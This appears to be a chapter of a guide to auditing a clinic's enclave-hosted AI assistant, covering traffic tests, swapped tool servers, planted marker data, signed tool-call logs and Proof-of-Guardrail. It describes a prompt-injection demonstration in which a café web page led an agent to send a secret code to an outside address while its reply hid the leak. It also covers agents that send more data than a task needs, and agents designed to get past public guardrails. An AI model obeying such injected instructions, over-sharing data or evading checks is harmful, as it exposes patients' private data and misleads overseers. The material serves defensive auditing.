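The auditor runs a test deployment with invented patients and records its traffic at the host. The test should cover start-up, every tool, failed calls, an idle night and an update, since software often contacts other services at such times.

Encryption hides the contents of this traffic, so the auditor can replace each tool server with one that records what it receives. If the measured configuration contains the server's address, the auditor needs a second build with a different address and certificate, and should confirm that nothing else differs between the two builds.

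Shiina and colleagues compared the tool requests their test servers received with CORDE's own log. All 13,402 requests matched an entry in the log, including the arguments.

This test can miss code that copies data only for one customer or only after a certain date, as well as unused routes out of the enclave. According to heise online's *Writing Help*, NCC Group found unnecessary network interfaces in WhatsApp's protected virtual machines that a compromised host could have used to take data out. An idle interface sends no packets, so the auditor has to list the interfaces as well as examine the traffic.

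### Swap a tool server's code

For the record store, the auditor adds one harmless line to the server's code and runs the result in a genuine enclave with a valid certificate. The assistant should refuse the connection before sending the access token. The auditor has to check on the modified server that nothing arrived, because a client can send data and still show an error on the doctor's screen.

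The auditor then repeats the test with an old attestation report, an empty free field, a changed tool description, and a swap during an open conversation. Trail of Bits thinks that tests like these, which use deliberately bad input, could have caught many of the problems it found at WhatsApp. In one case, the client accepted the security patch level the firmware reported without checking it against AMD's signed certificate, so compromised old firmware could have passed as current.

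The assistant would keep calling the web search after a similar swap, because it has no measurement to check. The clinic therefore has to name the search company in its claim.

### Plant marked data

The auditor puts unique invented details into test records and looks for them in every tool's arguments. *ContextLeak* (2025) uses three kinds of marker that also suit this test: random strings, rare words and false facts.

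Random strings are easy to search for but can produce a false pass. Tinfoil's filter removes account numbers and leaves names, so it might delete a marker that looks like an account number and let the patient's name through. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which plants markers to trace AI agents to their owners, found that some markers disappeared when a language model extracted the text of a web page. A test patient therefore needs a random string, a distinctive name and an odd fact, such as an allergy to a rare fruit. Someone also has to look for reworded versions of the fact.

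Agents can leak data without an attacker. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as emailing one date from a transaction record, and checked which other fields the agents sent. They tested five existing agents, including Codex and Claude Code, on the same model with simulated tools. Of 2,337 routes from a data source to an outside recipient, 759 (32%) carried more data than the task needed. A separate check found that about 92% of AgentRaft's findings were correct, so the true share may be nearer 30%.

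In controlled tests, 300 unguided prompts reached fewer than 20% of the affected routes, while 150 prompts written for particular routes reached almost 99%. The auditor should therefore write prompts for every pairing of a tool that reads private data with a tool that sends data out. Tinfoil found that most personal data got into search queries when users asked the assistant to verify something specific, such as a bank account or an identity document, so the test should include such requests.

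The auditor should plant hostile instructions too. In a demonstration by Shiina and colleagues, a user gave an agent a secret reference code and asked it not to send the code outside. The user later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained an instruction to open a "verification" address containing the code, and the agent followed it. Its answer gave only the opening hours, so an auditor who read only the answers would have missed the leak.

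If n independent runs produce no leak, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, this upper bound is 1%. A clinic with 1,000 conversations a day could therefore still have ten leaks a day, and more if real prompts are riskier than the test prompts.

### Disable each tool

The auditor switches off one tool at a time, obtains a new measurement and repeats the traffic test. If traffic to that tool's server continues, another part of the service may be using the same connection, or the vendor may only have hidden the tool from the model. If the measurement stays the same, the vendor can switch the tool back on unnoticed.

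In the clinic, switching off the page fetcher removes every website from the list of recipients, but the list stays the same without the interpreter. Some leaks need two tools, such as the referral letter leak, which used the record store and the page fetcher. An auditor can test all 16 combinations of four tools, but 20 tools have more than a million.

### What records of tool calls can prove

The clinic needs records to learn what happened in a real conversation, because tests with invented patients cannot show this. Siddique points out that an ordinary log is only as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. cMCP's signed records, Omega's tamper-evident log and ACLE-MCP's receipts all reduce the need to trust the record keeper.

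Before user data leaves the service, CORDE requires the service to write the exact content, the recipient and a reason to a log in a second enclave and wait for confirmation. The log numbers each user's entries. It signs the latest entry number together with a random number from the user, so the user can detect a missing entry or an outdated copy. The operator could still write to one log and show users another. To prevent this, the service reports its log's public key, and the user checks that the entries come from the log with that key.

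When the researchers made the log fail, the corresponding tool calls were not sent. Logging added only 0.44% to the average time per task across 723 tasks. The stated reasons were less useful than the logged contents. The reason logged for the leak in the café demonstration was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would be equally true of a harmless call.

| Evidence | What it proves to an outsider | What it leaves open |
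|---|---|---|
| Operator's ordinary log | What the operator chose to record | Whether the record is true or complete |
| Record signed in the assistant's enclave | Measured code approved this request and tried to send it | Whether the server received it, and what happened next |
| Reply signed by the tool provider, covering the request | The provider received the request and gave this reply | Which code ran, and whether the provider kept a copy |
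| Attestation of the tool server | Which code handled the request | Flaws in that code, and later services that it doesn't verify |

For the web search, the clinic can obtain the second kind of evidence and perhaps the third. Neither proves that the search company deleted a query. Shiina and colleagues also exclude the recipient's later use of the data from CORDE's guarantees.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

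Records can also cover safety checks. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, consider a developer who promises to run a public *guardrail*, a program that checks an agent's actions or answers, but wants to keep the agent itself secret. Their system, published in March, works as follows:

1. The developer builds an enclave image from the guardrail and a public wrapper, which passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The platform measures this image.
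2. The developer loads the agent afterwards as a secret input, so the measurement does not cover it.
3. The agent answers a question x, and the guardrail checks the response r.
4. The wrapper obtains an attestation report that contains the measurement and Hash(x, r).
5. The user checks the report's signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the public code, and recomputes the hash.

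The researchers tested the system with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an AWS Nitro Enclave. Verification correctly failed in all 10 trials with altered guardrail code and all 200 with an altered report or response. In their chat demonstration, the report covered only the response, so a valid proof did not show which question the agent had answered.

Generating responses and running the guardrail took 25–38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing each report added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or about $140 a month instead of $8, mainly because the whole enclave image has to fit in memory. That is 18.5 times as much, but the ratio would be smaller for a service that already needs a larger machine.

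A valid proof shows that the check ran, but the check's verdict may be wrong. One of the tested guardrails, Llama Guard 3, detected only 54% of the unsafe content, so the other 46% could have gone out with a valid proof. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets past it. If the developer's private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it might bypass the guardrail altogether, so Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts and other non-executable files. They warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety.

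Another gap in the experiments was that Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave, and the wrapper reached it through OpenRouter. The proof therefore showed that measured code had requested a verdict, but not that Llama Guard had produced it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust outside services. The system also isn't designed to hide questions or answers from the developer, so the clinic would still need its other privacy protections.

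The same limits apply to filters for personal data. Tinfoil's *MCP web-search server* returns a field called `pii_checked`, which is true when the check has finished. Tinfoil warns that the filter may remove only part of a sensitive value and that the remaining query may still contain personal data. An auditor can use the field to find queries that skipped the check, but needs marked data to measure how often the filter is wrong.

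### The clinic's assessment

This assessment assumes the service has passed all six tests with the clinic's measured list in place. Every row also depends on the chip makers, the physical security of the data centres, and the reviewers not having missed a serious flaw.

| Tool | Strongest claim to patients | Evidence | Remaining trusted party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code interpreter | "Calculations on your data run in protected memory, and this tool cannot send data out." | Rebuilt measurement, source code without network access, and no traffic in tests | The reviewers of the interpreter and its sandbox |
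| Record store | "Only software that reviewers have checked can read your record there. Backups are encrypted." | Required measurement, attested connection, refusal of swapped code, and a recovery key that the clinic holds | The reviewers of the record store, and the clinic as keeper of the key |
| Web search | "The search company receives only the name of a medicine and a laboratory finding." | Measured code that builds each query from fixed lists, and marked-data tests | The search company and its index suppliers |
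| Page fetcher | "The assistant opens only pages that a search found or your doctor entered. Their operators can see which page it opened." | Measured rule on exact addresses, and tests with hostile pages | The operator of every page opened, and doctors who paste in addresses |

The clinic should not shorten this to "your data never leaves the secure environment", because the last two rows contradict it.

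With the page fetcher off, the privacy notice can say:

> Apart from your clinic, only the search company and its index suppliers receive readable information from the assistant, and they receive only the name of a medicine and a laboratory finding.

With the fetcher on, that sentence has to become:

> Besides your clinic, the search company and its index suppliers receive the name of a medicine and a laboratory finding. The operator of any web page the assistant opens learns which page it opened.

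The clinic can name every recipient in the first version, but the second includes website operators it cannot list in advance. If the vendor also removed the rule on exact addresses, the clinic would have to state in the notice that any website could receive information from a patient's record. Each change produces a new measurement, so the clinic can store every version of the notice with its reference value and accept a new value only after someone has checked the notice's wording.
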